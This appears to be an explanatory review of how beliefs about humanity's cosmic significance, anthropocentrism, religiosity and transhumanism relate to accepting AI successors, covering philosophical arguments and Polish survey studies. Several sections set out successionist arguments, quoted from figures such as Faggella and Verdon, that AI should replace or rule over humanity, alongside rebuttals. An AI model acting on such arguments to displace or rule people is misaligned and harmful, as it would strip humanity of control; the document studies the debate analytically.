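# Whether beliefs about human cosmic significance predict acceptance of AI successors

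## What is being asked and how researchers try to answer it

Cosmic significance is the importance of humanity, or of a single person, in the universe as a whole and not only to other people. Many people believe humanity has it, for religious or secular reasons. Successionism is the newer view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI successors to take over humanity's leading role or outlive humanity altogether. One might expect people who hold the first belief to reject the second, since anyone who thinks the universe would lose something irreplaceable without humans has a reason to object to their replacement. Whether they actually do is an empirical question, which psychologists have mostly studied indirectly, through research on how people regard animals, robots and the human place in nature.

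People who agree that machines can surpass humans can still disagree about whether machines should replace them. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, sees no scientific or engineering reason why humans must always be superior to machines. He contrasts himself with Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher who organised a symposium on building an AI worthy of replacing humanity, according to Vox's *The people who want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Shapiro says Faggella thinks humans have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro used to believe something similar but now rejects it.

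To learn which beliefs go together in the wider public, researchers have to measure worldview and attitudes to AI in the same people, because two commentators cannot show this. The results depend a good deal on exactly what they measure.

### The four worldview variables

Social scientists call a belief in human superiority a construct. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) describes a construct as an abstract characteristic that nobody can observe directly and that researchers assess through specific questions. Typically, a respondent rates several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the researchers average the ratings into one score. The four constructs that matter here are anthropocentrism, speciesism, religiosity and transhumanism.

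Anthropocentrism is the set of beliefs that humans are unique, superior and the proper measure of value. It includes the claims that humans are the summit of evolution or creation, that they have properties found nowhere else, that only they can know the world as it is, and that their good outranks the good of other creatures. The word also has narrower uses. In environmental ethics, *Anthropocentrism* (Kopnina, Washington and colleagues) defines it as the belief that value is human-centred and all other beings are means to human ends. *Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) studies "moral anthropocentrism", which it defines only as the view that humans should have moral priority over others. None of these is quite the same as belief in human cosmic significance, because someone can put humans ahead of every animal and still think that neither matters on a cosmic scale.

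Speciesism means giving a being more or less moral weight because of its species. Caviola, Everett and Faber (2018), in *The Moral Standing of Animals*, built the six-item scale that measures it. They point out that people can also be speciesist in how they treat different animals, for example when they cherish dogs but farm pigs, although the two have similar mental capacities. So a person can be speciesist about pigs without thinking about humanity's place in the cosmos.

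Speciesism also differs from anthropocentrism in the reasons behind it. Someone who gives humans priority over chimpanzees purely because humans can plan, reason and use language would have to extend the same standing to an equally clever chimpanzee or extraterrestrial, whereas a speciesist would not. In six studies with 2,217 participants, Caviola and colleagues found that most people still prioritized humans over animals with equal or more advanced mental capacities, although capacity had some influence.

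The same researchers distinguish two forms of speciesism. Under species-relativism, everyone should favour their own kind, so humans should save humans and a member of another species should save its own. Under species-absolutism, humans are worth more, so even a non-human ought to put them first. Only the absolutist makes anything like a claim about humanity's standing in the universe. A relativist could oppose replacement by AI just as firmly, out of loyalty to humans, while conceding that an AI would be right to take the other side.

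Speciesism scores do not directly measure attitudes toward AI, because the scale's items concern topics such as circus animals, medical experiments and legal rights for chimpanzees. The nearest equivalent for artificial minds is substratism, or giving a being less moral weight because it is not made of biological material. Pauketat (2021), in *Psychological Perspectives Relevant to Artificial Sentience*, describes it as a psychological process similar to speciesism. One person can still show the two to different degrees, so a committed vegan, for example, may feel no concern for a robot.

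Religiosity, or how strongly a person believes in and practises a religion, is an imperfect stand-in for human exceptionalism. In *Religiosity and support for killing animals*, a study of a large sample of American undergraduates, support for killing animals was higher among students who were very religious or not religious at all than among the moderately religious. Belief in God, taken by itself, went with less support for killing. Some secular people therefore have little regard for animals, and some believers care about them, though such believers may be rarer among activists. *Atheism in the American Animal Rights Movement* draws on a 2017 survey of 287 American vegans, of whom 210 were atheists or agnostics and 77 were neither.

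Transhumanism is the view that humans should use technology to go beyond their present biological limits. Many transhumanists may not welcome AI successors. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that many people in Silicon Valley who want "posthumans" to supplant the biological species reject AI successionism, because they want those posthumans to be transformed versions of human beings. Torres is a fierce critic of this outlook, but the distinction holds regardless, because a person can want to upload their own mind to a computer and still be appalled at leaving the future to machines that were never human.

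### Moral status, legal rights and replacement

Attitudes to AI need the same care, because discussions often run three of them together.

Granting an AI moral status means holding that its interests count morally for their own sake. Pauketat lists some of the ways researchers ask about this. One is a checklist on which people tick the entities they feel morally obliged to show concern for, which has included a robot and a computer emulation of a whole brain. Another is a scale on which people place entities in nearer or farther circles of moral concern. Some research uses the looser phrase "moral consideration". Harris and Anthis (2021), who reviewed 294 publications in *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, note that consideration in their sense does not necessarily imply intrinsic moral value. Some scholars think people should treat robots well for the sake of human character.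 A respondent with that view would favour kindness to robots without granting them moral status.

Supporting legal rights for AI is a different matter, since legal standing is granted for many reasons. One scholar in that review, Chopra, dismisses civil rights for robots as "fanciful" but argues that computer programs should be legal agents, to protect the people who use and deal with them. It is just as coherent to think that some future AI could suffer, and that its suffering would matter, but to oppose giving it rights for fear of the effects on human society.

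Accepting that AI replaces humanity goes well beyond granting it moral status or legal protection. Someone might grant AI both while insisting that humans stay in charge, just as most people who think chimpanzees matter morally do not want them to run the world. Someone who values intelligence or discovery might even welcome AI successors without thinking they can feel anything.

Acceptance is hard to define. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) recounts a conversation with someone building AI at a large laboratory who expects a superintelligent AI to rule over humanity permanently. He called this "not my preferred outcome", though better than everyone dying. If a survey asked whether he would accept rule by AI, he might well say yes, and an analyst could then group him with people who welcome it. He was also talking about a world in which humans survive without power, which is a different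 prospect from extinction. If a survey question about "replacement" does not specify which of these it means, some respondents will answer about one and some about the other.

Wording matters for the easier attitudes too. Harris and Anthis found five papers with surveys on whether artificial entities might warrant moral consideration in future, and agreement ranged from 9.4% to 70%. The surveys differed in their questions, nationalities and samples, which included students, online participants and members of the World Transhumanist Association. Research has grown since 2021, but Dreksler and colleagues still wrote in 2025 that studies of public opinion on AI make too little use of validated measures, meaning questionnaires checked against other evidence. Most of the evidence on how worldview relates to AI concerns moral status, and few studies directly test attitudes to replacement.

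### How to read the numbers

Most of the findings are correlations. A correlation, written r, measures how closely two scores follow a straight line when plotted against each other. It ranges from −1 to 1. At 1 all the points fall on a rising line, at −1 they all fall on a descending line, and at 0 there is no straight-line relationship.

Suppose researchers survey 200 people, score each on anthropocentrism and on how much moral status they grant a household robot, and find a correlation of r = −0.30. More anthropocentric people tend to grant the robot less. Squaring r gives the share of variance, r², which is the proportion of the differences between people on one score that a straight line drawn from the other can account for. Here it is 0.09, or 9%, which leaves 91% unaccounted for. If both scores follow a bell curve, about 60 in every 100 people with above-average anthropocentrism will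 grant the robot less moral status than average and about 40 will grant it more, so anthropocentrism is a poor guide to any individual's view.

Correlations in this field are often about this size. When Caviola, Everett and Faber developed their scale with 1,108 Americans, speciesism and ethical vegetarianism (the belief that eating animals or their products is wrong) emerged as separate factors, with a correlation of −0.35. The two attitudes might seem near opposites, yet they share only about 12% of their variance. A correlation is statistically significant if chance alone would seldom produce one that far from zero. It can still be small, since with a thousand respondents an r of 0.07 passes the usual test.

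Researchers often want to consider several influences at once, so they use regression, which predicts one score from a set of others. The standardised regression coefficient, β, is the number of standard deviations by which the outcome is predicted to differ when one predictor differs by one standard deviation and the others are held constant. (A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average.) With a single predictor, β equals r, so in the invented survey it is −0.30. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points for anthropocentrism and 1.2 for moral status, a person who scores 1.5 points higher on anthropocentrism is predicted to score about 0.36 points lower on moral status. Adding other predictors can make β shrink, grow or change sign.

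A mediator is a variable that carries some of the relationship between two others. The usual candidate in this research is mind perception, which is how far a person believes that an entity can think and feel. Perhaps anthropocentric people grant the robot less because they see less of a mind in it. Suppose that in the invented survey β from anthropocentrism to perceived mind is −0.40, and β from perceived mind to moral status, with anthropocentrism held constant, is 0.50. The indirect path is the product of the two:

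−0.40 × 0.50 = −0.20

The remaining −0.10 is the direct path, which does not pass through perceived mind. Adding the indirect path's −0.20 gives the original −0.30, so on these figures perceived mind accounts for two thirds of the relationship.

That arithmetic assumes the order of the arrows and cannot test it. The invented survey is cross-sectional, meaning it measures everything at the same time, so its numbers would look the same if people first decided that robots do not count and then played down robots' minds to match. Caviola, Everett and Faber cite research in which people were more likely to deny mental states to animals if they had recently eaten meat or expected to eat it soon, so a judgement about minds can follow from a person's behaviour. A third factor, such as upbringing or politics, could also shape both anthropocentrism and views of robots without either affecting the other.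 The study of undergraduates and animal killing is also correlational, which the researcher Lifshin named as its main limitation in PsyPost's *Those high and low in religiosity are more likely to support the killing of animals*. When people high and low in religiosity resemble each other and those in the middle differ, as in that study, a straight line fitted to the data can be nearly flat, and a reader who saw only an r close to zero could wrongly conclude that religiosity was irrelevant.

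Experiments can identify causes by randomly assigning what each participant sees. In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024), each participant made 13 choices between AIs described by seven features, and the researchers randomised the level of each feature. A strong capacity for moral judgement raised the probability that participants favoured an AI by about 24 percentage points compared with no such capacity. A human-like body raised it by about 16 points compared with no body. Because of the randomisation, these differences are effects of the features rather than of who was answering. Researchers cannot randomly assign a religion or a lifelong view of humanity. At most they can prompt people to think about such things for a few minutes, so to study worldview they mostly compare people who already differ.

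## Arguments from humanity's place in the universe

The belief that humanity matters in the universe can lead to different views of AI successors. Some who hold it may conclude that nothing should replace humans. Others may value humans for their intelligence or capacity for experience, and so welcome an AI with more of it. Transhumanists often want humans to turn themselves into something new. Some philosophers think humanity's place in the universe is irrelevant to the question of AI successors.

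### How humanity could matter to the universe

The usual argument against human cosmic significance is that nothing human can matter much because humans live on one small planet in an observable universe at least 93 billion light years across. Kahane (2013), in *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, argues that this is a mistake.

Kahane starts by separating value from significance. A stain on a suit is slightly bad, but someone who has just witnessed a terrible tragedy should not be thinking about it. Although the stain is as bad as before, it no longer deserves attention because something far worse is in view. For Kahane, a thing's significance is how much attention it deserves, which depends on what else of value is around. Its cosmic significance is how much attention it deserves given everything in the universe.

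On this argument, the size of the universe does not affect significance. Pain is bad because of how it feels, and it feels the same in a small universe as in a vast one. Significance does fall when other things also merit concern. Someone in agony among rows of fellow sufferers gets a small share of an observer's concern, while a lone sufferer gets all of it, whether in a closet or in an enormous empty hall. As far as anyone knows, the universe is much more like the empty hall, because lifeless gas giants and black holes do not matter in themselves.

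Kahane argues that humans and other sentient creatures on Earth have value, and that if there is no life elsewhere, nothing else in the universe does. Life on Earth would then be the only thing that matters, which would give it immense cosmic significance. To show that humanity in particular is significant, he adds the premise that human intelligence, with the achievements and failures it makes possible, has a distinctive and superior kind of value. He thinks nearly everyone accepts this premise, although they disagree about whether the reason is rational agency, morality, love or a greater capacity for well-being.

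Humanity could be the most important thing in the universe while any one person has almost no importance, because each person competes for attention with all the others, who numbered more than seven billion when Kahane was writing.

Danaher (2013), in *Are we cosmically insignificant?*, turns the idea into a fraction:

significance of a thing = value of the thing ÷ value of everything in the universe

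"Value" has to include bad things as well as good ones. In a universe that contains one tortured child and nothing else of moral concern, the torture has a significance of 1. If ten thousand children suffer in the same way, the significance of each child's torture drops to 1/10,000, though no child suffers any less. Dividing by the size of the universe instead would mean that the torture mattered more in a universe the size of a bedroom than in one the size of a football field, which Danaher considers absurd.

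One objection is that other things might have value too. If the Grand Canyon is valuable for its own sake, so presumably are the canyons on trillions of other planets, and their combined value could far exceed humanity's. Kahane replies that anyone choosing between a barren universe full of elaborate canyons and one with dull terrain but sentient life would know that the second was better. He has no such answer to the possibility of other civilisations. He assumes that if they exist, there are very many of them, which would greatly reduce humanity's significance. He therefore concludes that humanity may be immensely significant, but that nobody can yet tell.

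Hughes (2017), in *Do we matter in the cosmos?*, doubts that competition from other minds explains why people feel small. Pascal and John Updike described the feeling in terms of vast spaces and brief lives, and neither mentioned alien civilisations. Hughes himself feels equally unimportant whether he imagines a universe full of life or a barren one. He thinks people are reacting to their lack of causal power, which differs from lack of value. For example, a body of warm, moist air that turns a storm into a hurricane over uninhabited land is causally significant but has no value, good or bad. Humans have almost no such influence on the wider universe, and Hughes suspects they would feel rather pleased with themselves if they could steer distant stars. He sees no cause for despair, because power is valuable only as a means and most of what people care about is on Earth.

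This psychological hypothesis rests on a handful of writers and one philosopher's introspection. It does not refute Kahane, whose conclusion is about whether humanity matters, not how people feel about it. But it suggests a problem for surveys, because two people might agree that humanity is insignificant in the universe for different reasons. One might think human lives have little value, while the other knows that humans cannot move galaxies. Only the first answer is evidence about whether the person would regard humanity's replacement as a loss.

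### If AI minds have value too

Kahane's argument concerns life on other planets, but one can extend it to AI. Suppose that humans account for 95 of every 100 units of value in the universe and other animals for the remaining 5, so that humanity's significance, its share of the total, is 0.95. If people then build AI minds with a combined value of 900 units, the total rises to 1,000 and humanity's share falls to 0.095. Human lives are worth as much as before, but they have lost most of their claim on an impartial observer's attention, just as they would if astronomers found a galaxy full of civilisations.

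The real imbalance could be far greater. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, expects digital intelligence to exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more, according to Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), an edited Chinese translation of an interview he gave that December. If value were proportional to intelligence, humanity's share of the total would be around a millionth or smaller.

This would not imply that humans should be replaced. In the invented example, a universe with humans, animals and AIs has 1,000 units of value, and removing the humans reduces that to 905. Replacing humans is an improvement only if the AIs could not exist or flourish while humans remain.

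An advocate of replacement could use Kahane's claim that, while it is good that beings like us exist, it is "not especially important that these beings would be us humans", since others as good or much better could have emerged. But Kahane is talking about what might have happened. Now that humans are here, he adds, they are not at all easily replaceable if life is rare. Valuable AIs would weaken that point by providing a possible replacement. Kahane's definition of importance also covers what a thing brings about as well as what it possesses, so humanity could be immensely significant as the origin of valuable AIs even if it then died out. These two points about AI extend Kahane's reasoning to a case he was not discussing.

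If AIs have no value of their own, perhaps because they feel nothing, they add nothing to the total, however capable they are. Humanity's share stays at 0.95, and a universe in which AIs replaced humans would lose nearly all its value.

### Human life as irreplaceable

Christianity offers one of the oldest reasons to think that nothing could take humanity's place. The philosopher Bernard Williams, who did not share the belief, describes it in *The Human Prejudice* (2006). For Renaissance Christians, God's decision to become a human being showed that humans had a special role in the scheme of things, whether or not they were admirable. Martin Luther thought humans were hideously fallen and could do nothing about it by their own efforts, but he still thought their fate was a central concern of God's. Worth of this kind comes from a relationship with God, so a machine could not acquire it by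 outperforming people. In his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, which Sigal Samuel quotes in Vox, Pope Leo argues from human dignity that people in the era of AI have a "pressing duty to remain profoundly human".

Kahane thinks humanity would be less significant if God existed, because a perfect being would be the most important thing there is and humans would have negligible value by comparison. Angels might rank above humans as well. A believer could answer that rank doesn't matter, because God's concern for humans need not depend on it, just as parents' love for a child does not depend on the child being the most valuable person in the world.

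It is harder to say why that concern could never extend to a machine. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says 'Good Chance' Humans Are Made in God's Image* (2026) reports that Musk, referring to Tesla's humanoid robot, added that "to Optimus, we are the gods". If worth came simply from resembling one's maker, the robot might have a little of it too. To rule this out, a believer has to hold that God gives his creatures something, such as a soul, that human engineers cannot give a machine.

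Some versions are secular, including several in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025). According to what Torres calls the argument from cosmic significance, which cites the philosopher Toby Ord, humans may be the only moral agents that will ever arise in the universe, meaning the only beings able to do something because it is right. Hans Jonas argued similarly that humans are the only creatures that we know of who can take responsibility for their actions. He called them "the foothold for a moral universe in the physical world", and concluded that people must never act in ways that destroy the future possibility of such life.

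But moral agency is not tied to a species, so an AI that acted on moral reasons would keep the foothold. Some writers already define humanity broadly enough to include such an AI. Nick Bostrom has defined it as "Earth-originating intelligent life", while Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count any descendants of comparable moral status as human, even non-biological ones. Torres points out that, on Bostrom's definition, an AI could kill every member of *Homo sapiens* without causing human extinction. Two people who both say they want to avoid human extinction may therefore disagree completely about successors.

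The best reply is that people value particular things, not only the general qualities those things have. Samuel Scheffler, another philosopher, argues that valuing something partly means wanting it to last. Much of what people treasure is human activity, such as singing, family celebrations, jokes and acts of kindness. People who love these things don't want them replaced with something better, just as parents don't want to exchange their child for a cleverer one. This is persuasive, but it doesn't depend on humanity's place in the universe. Scheffler's reason to keep humans around is that humans care about human life, and that reason would be just as good if the universe were full of other minds.

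### Humanity as a stage of mind

Successionists agree that something about humans matters enormously, but question why it must stay human. At his 2025 symposium in New York, Faggella compared consciousness, perhaps the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, to a flame, and humanity to the torch that currently carries it. He suggested that if AI could carry the flame much further and create forms of bliss and moral value that people cannot imagine, we should let it. The alternative, he said, was to tie our moral aspirations "eternally to 23 chromosomes". Samuel, who attended, reports that the audience applauded loudly.

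The physicist Guillaume Verdon puts more weight on intelligence. He founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement to develop advanced AI as fast as possible. He describes it as a "meta-religion" of faith in the universe's drive toward increasingly intelligent systems, and has written that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Shapiro rejects replacement but takes seriously a related argument from the physicist Max Tegmark. According to this argument, genes more or less dictate what most organisms do, while humans can also learn, and a machine could even redesign its own hardware. The argument treats humans as an intermediate stage, with no obvious reason for development to stop with them.

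Google co-founder Larry Page made the moral version of the point in 2015. By Musk's account in the December interview, he told Page at a birthday party in Napa Valley that the future must contain humans and not only machine consciousness. Page called him a speciesist for favouring humans, and Musk asked which team Page was on. Page's reasons are known only second-hand. The charge still has force, because if a being's worth does not depend on its species, then preferring a human to an equally conscious machine looks uncomfortably like preferring one's own race.

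Samuel objects that nobody can be more valuable in absolute terms, because value is always value to someone, and humans are valuable to themselves. Kahane offers an answer to this, although he was writing against other opponents. Even if all value ultimately comes from human attitudes, people can still judge things far outside human life. For example, the agony of a dying prehistoric mammal was bad millions of years before anyone existed to think so. By the same reasoning, people could judge that an AI's happiness was good even if it wasn't good for them.

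A bigger gap in the argument is the step from claiming that AIs could be more valuable to concluding that they should replace humans. If consciousness is so precious, killing eight billion conscious humans would destroy something precious, and a future with both humans and AIs would contain more consciousness. Faggella needs some further reason to think that humans would be in the way.

Faggella and Verdon also need different things to be true of an AI successor. An AI that could outthink everyone but felt nothing would satisfy someone who cared only about intelligence, but not Faggella, who also wants conscious experience to continue. A researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that it was fine if humans did not survive, because AIs had learned from human text and so the human spirit would live on, but a machine could preserve that text without experiencing anything.

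Musk's remarks show how easily admiration for intelligence can lead to either conclusion. In August 2014, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, he hoped that humans were not just "the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. In January 2026 he argued that humans might be the only intelligent life in the universe and that his companies were the way to save them (Rogelberg, 2026, *Elon Musk makes the case for why his $2.2 trillion tech empire*). Then on 5 October he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

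Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many people, including the AI critic Gary Marcus, who called it terrifying, took Musk's post to mean that AI should replace humanity. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) noted that Musk still had concerns about AI safety. Two months later he told an interviewer that humans should remain as a backup, because nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence is. He said the future he likes best is the one in Iain Banks's *Culture* novels, where superintelligent AIs look after people. He may have changed his mind, or he may always have wanted humans and AI to coexist. Either way, it would be hard to guess his views on replacement from his belief that intelligence is rare and precious.

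### Successors who used to be human

Transhumanists who reject AI successionism object to independent AIs that would, as Torres puts it, "displace us like an invasive species". They want successors that develop from existing people. Transformation is attractive because, if it works, nobody has to lose anything. Someone who gains a longer life, then a better memory, then a digital body might still be the same person throughout. Humans have also always changed. Samuel points out that farming changed their diet and thereby their jaws, so it would be arbitrary to treat their present form as final.

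Peter Thiel, the technology investor, seems to hold a view like this. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) describes how he hesitated at length when a journalist asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure. He eventually answered yes, then said he wants technology to let people remake their hearts, minds and entire bodies. Torres also cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has argued that people will survive superintelligence only by merging with machines. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that digital human minds "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations", though he adds that this carries risks. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that the biological species should die out.

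One obvious difficulty is deciding how much a successor can change before it is no longer one of us. Musk's interviewer asked him whether someone would still be human after engineers had rewritten all of their DNA, and Musk said yes, if that person behaved just like ordinary people in everyday life. That test gives odd results, since a mind with vastly greater powers would fail it and a good imitation of a human might pass. Memory and consent are more promising criteria. A person who remembers choosing each change has a link to the original person that no AI trained on human writing has. But this link weakens over generations. The great-grandchildren of uploaded people would never have had human bodies, and would be connected to humanity only by descent and upbringing. Someone could argue that an AI brought up on human culture has a weaker connection of the same kind.

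Torres has a more practical worry about the coexistence view, Torres's term for wanting posthumans to exist alongside ordinary humans without taking over. Torres thinks coexistence would not last, because unmodified humans would be economically and politically useless to posthumans while still consuming resources. Torres therefore opposes transformation as well as displacement. The prediction assumes that posthumans would value others only for their usefulness, which would not be true of the guardian AIs that Musk hopes for. But the worry has some support, since a biologist at Faggella's symposium who was enthusiastic about merging with AI said that only a select group of people would make it through.

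### Loyalty without cosmic standing

Williams thought people could put humans first without claiming that humans have cosmic significance. In his view, there is no cosmic point of view, so people are mistaken to despair that human activities fail some test of cosmic significance. He thought no such test exists and called the idea of one "a relic of a world not yet thoroughly disenchanted". When people favour humans over other creatures, they need only mean that humans are "more important to us". Rescuers who hear that there are human beings in a burning building do everything they can to get them out, without first asking how rational or self-aware each one is.

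He was just as suspicious of people who replace "human" with impressive qualities such as rationality. He argued that anyone who thinks it simply better for the world to contain those qualities is imagining that the universe is on their side. He was writing about Peter Singer's critics and allies in animal ethics, but the argument also applies to Verdon's faith that the universe favors more intelligence.

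Kahane's example of the prehistoric mammal is a fair reply to some of this, since it shows that one can compare values on a large scale without believing that the universe itself values anything. But Williams also argued that taking in all the suffering in the world at once, as an ideal impartial observer would, would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who truly acted on it would annihilate the planet if they could. In his view, we have to care more about some creatures than others to stay sane. Kahane could answer that weighing suffering does not require feeling it.

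Williams distinguished favoring humans from racism by observing that racists seldom cite race alone as their reason. When challenged, they make up claims about the other group's intelligence or morals. People who rescue humans because they are human offer no such excuse and don't seem to need one. He also thought it mattered that animals cannot ask for a justification, so the only question about them is how humans should treat them. That difference would not apply to an AI that could argue for itself.

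Williams considered a similar case. Suppose benevolent aliens arrive who have long experience of running peaceful societies and have found that too much attachment to one's own species causes trouble. They propose to cure humans of it painlessly, along with some human cultural peculiarities. Some people would collaborate on principle. Others would resist under a banner such as "Defend humanity", and Williams thought their loyalty to their species was a perfectly intelligible ethical motive. In a harder version, the aliens conclude, fairly and with full knowledge of history, that things will never improve in this part of the universe until humans are gone. Collaborators who had given up every partiality for humans could not be sure that their reluctance to agree was more than prejudice. At this point, he wrote, the only question left seems to be "Which side are you on?", which is nearly what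 Musk says he asked Page.

Group loyalty is dangerous because it can excuse almost anything, and Williams admitted that it often comes with lies about outsiders and with violence. He also showed only that species loyalty can be a reason, without saying how heavily it should weigh against, for instance, the suffering of a billion AI minds. His defenders can at least reply that loyalty does not require indifference to outsiders. Williams regarded concern for animals as part of being humane, and the same could be true of concern for AIs.

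Torres disregards humanity's place in the universe for a different reason. On what Torres calls equivalence views, human extinction is bad only insofar as it causes suffering or cuts lives short, and the later absence of humans is no further loss. Torres accepts this with some qualifications, and so regards an AI killing everyone as an unimaginable catastrophe. But Torres sees nothing bad in people freely deciding to have no more children and leaving the planet to machines. Someone loyal to humanity in Williams's sense would presumably regret that second outcome.

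### What each view predicts

If people's views on AI successors depend on whether they believe human life is irreplaceable, those who give humanity more cosmic significance should be less willing to accept such successors. Religious respondents should remain opposed even when researchers describe the AI as conscious and wise. Respondents who reason as Ord and Jonas do should become more accepting if they come to believe that the AI is a real moral agent.

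Successionist reasoning implies the opposite relationship. The more importance people attach to mind in general, the more willing they should be to accept an AI successor, provided they think it can have the kind of mind that matters. Someone who agrees with Faggella about consciousness but believes that machines feel nothing should firmly oppose replacement.

The wording of the question should matter most for transhumanists. They are probably much happier with uploaded or enhanced humans than with AIs that have no human past, so a survey that asks only about "posthumans" would make them look like successionists.

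Williams's view suggests that loyalty to humans predicts rejection of AI successors and that belief in humanity's cosmic significance adds nothing to the prediction. The two may well go together, since people who are fond of humanity may also like to think that it matters to the universe. Belief in cosmic significance could then correlate clearly and negatively with acceptance, but its regression coefficient (β) would fall to about zero once researchers controlled for loyalty.

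Any of these patterns will be hard to see if hardly anyone accepts replacement, as Torres believes, because scores that barely vary cannot correlate strongly with anything. Opposite patterns can also cancel out. Suppose that half the respondents who answer a question about humanity's cosmic significance are thinking of the species, and that among them the correlation with accepting AI successors is −0.40. The other half are thinking of mind in general, and among them it is +0.40. If the two halves have the same average and spread of scores, the correlation in the whole sample is zero, although the belief is strongly related to acceptance in everyone who took part. With 80% thinking of the species and 20% of mind, it is

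0.8 × (−0.40) + 0.2 × 0.40 = −0.24

A researcher could separate the groups by asking respondents to imagine that conscious, thriving AIs have outlived humanity, then asking whether the universe has lost anything the AIs could not replace.

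## Belief that humans are special in the universe

Psychologists have no standard questionnaire that measures only belief in humanity's cosmic significance. The closest is the Anthropocentric Beliefs Scale, which Polish researchers developed with debates about the environment in mind and later used to study attitudes to robots. Other researchers have asked people whether a robot could ever have the qualities they consider human, or whether their own lives matter to the universe.

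### The Anthropocentric Beliefs Scale

A respondent's score on the short version of the scale is their average agreement, from 1 to 7, with four statements. Fortuna, Łysiak and colleagues (2022) give the wording in *Barriers of Human and Nonhuman Agents' Integration in Positive Hybrid Systems*.

The statement closest to a belief in cosmic significance is "Man is a unique being, a special one in the Universe", though the two are not quite the same. An astronomer who thinks intelligent life is extremely rare could agree with the statement without thinking that rarity makes humans valuable.

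Another statement describes man as the final link in the evolution of nature or, in religious terms, "the crown of creation". It is about rank, but anyone who believes humans are the final link has also ruled out a successor, which the scale's designers probably did not intend. The statement that only man can know the world objectively is about an ability, and a respondent might one day accept that a machine has it. The last statement, which puts the good of man above the needs of any other creature, is about priority. Williams could have accepted something like it out of loyalty to humans.

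Averaging the four ratings hides these differences. Someone who gives 7 to the statements about the universe and the crown of creation and 1 to the other two scores 4. Someone who gives the opposite ratings also scores 4, although only the first person believes humans are special in the universe.

Such people are probably uncommon. When the scale's designers tested whether the four kinds of belief form separate dimensions, they found only one. In the Polish studies below, the scale's Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer a set of questions and has a maximum of 1, was between 0.81 and 0.85. For four statements, that implies an average correlation between pairs of 0.5 to 0.6. A typical pair therefore shares about a quarter to a third of its variance, so people could easily accept one statement and doubt another. The studies report results only for the average of the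 four statements, so the statement about the universe might account for most of the scale's predictive power or none of it.

### A chimpanzee, a robot and a cyborg

Polish researchers used the scale in three online studies of moral status, each with different participants. Participants in the first study read about Sarah, a chimpanzee, and saw a photograph. The second study did the same with Sophia, a humanoid robot to which Saudi Arabia gave citizenship in 2017, and the third with Neil Harbisson, a colour-blind artist with an implant in his skull that turns visual signals into sound.

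Participants answered seven questions about the character's moral status, including whether it had a right to life and freedom, should have human rights, and could become an equal member of a human community such as a family. They then rated how much they agreed that it had a mind and that it had a soul, before completing the anthropocentrism scale.

More anthropocentric people tended to grant less moral status to the chimpanzee, the robot and Harbisson. The researchers had expected this for the chimpanzee and the robot, but they had expected the opposite for Harbisson. People in earlier research had given a cyborg the same moral status as an ordinary human, so it seemed likely that those who rank humans highest would rank him highly too.

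| Character | Participants analysed | Correlation with moral status (r) | Path through mind | Path through soul | Direct path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 315 | −0.17 | −0.04 | −0.15 | not significant |
| Humanoid robot | 215 | −0.27 | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.16 |
| Cyborg artist | 202 | −0.29 | −0.07 | −0.15 | −0.07 (not significant) |

These relationships are weak. If scores follow a bell curve, about 59 in every 100 people with above-average anthropocentrism would grant Sophia less moral status than average, and about 55 would do so for the chimpanzee. With samples of this size, the gap between −0.17 and −0.27 could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence that anthropocentrism matters more for machines than for animals.

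The result for Harbisson is the most surprising, because he is human. Fortuna and colleagues suggest that anthropocentric people see his implant as a step towards dehumanisation, and they connect this with Christian objections to altering a creature made in God's image. If that is right, people who think humans are special may also be wary of successors who start out as humans and change themselves. But the study had no comparison character without an implant. Anthropocentric respondents might have been just as cool towards any eccentric artist, particularly since earlier Polish research cited in the study links anthropocentrism to right-wing authoritarianism.

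The researchers then tested whether anthropocentric people grant less moral status because they see less of a mind or soul in the character. For Sophia, β from anthropocentrism to perceived mind was −0.19, and β from perceived mind to moral status was 0.43. The figures for the soul were −0.22 and 0.13. Multiplying along each path and adding the two gives the indirect part of the relationship:

(−0.19 × 0.43) + (−0.22 × 0.13) ≈ −0.11

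The direct path was −0.16, and together they make up the whole correlation:

−0.11 + (−0.16) = −0.27

Anthropocentrism accounts for about 7% of the differences in how much moral status people granted the robot Sophia. Differences in how much mind and soul people attributed to Sophia account for about two fifths of this relationship. The rest remains even among people who credit Sophia with equal amounts of both.

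The researchers think this remainder shows that anthropocentric people reject the robot simply because it is artificial. That would fit the arguments that no mental ability could give a machine human standing. But the remainder may also partly reflect crude measurement. Each participant rated Sophia's mind with a single answer, and when researchers measure a mediator crudely, some of the indirect effect is counted as direct. A longer questionnaire about what Sophia can think and feel might bring the direct effect of −0.16 considerably closer to zero.

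Anthropocentrism predicts ratings of the soul much more strongly for the chimpanzee Sarah and for Harbisson than for the robot Sophia. With each additional point of anthropocentrism, people's rating of Sarah's soul fell by 0.42 to 0.71 points. Sophia's fell by only 0.03 to 0.13 points, presumably because almost everyone thought she had no soul.

### Problems with the three studies

The researchers analysed only people who said that both the mind and the soul exist. This excluded 35% of the participants in the chimpanzee study and 39% in the cyborg study. Most of those excluded probably had doubts about the soul. The results therefore leave out many secular people, including the kind of materialist who might be most open to a machine successor.

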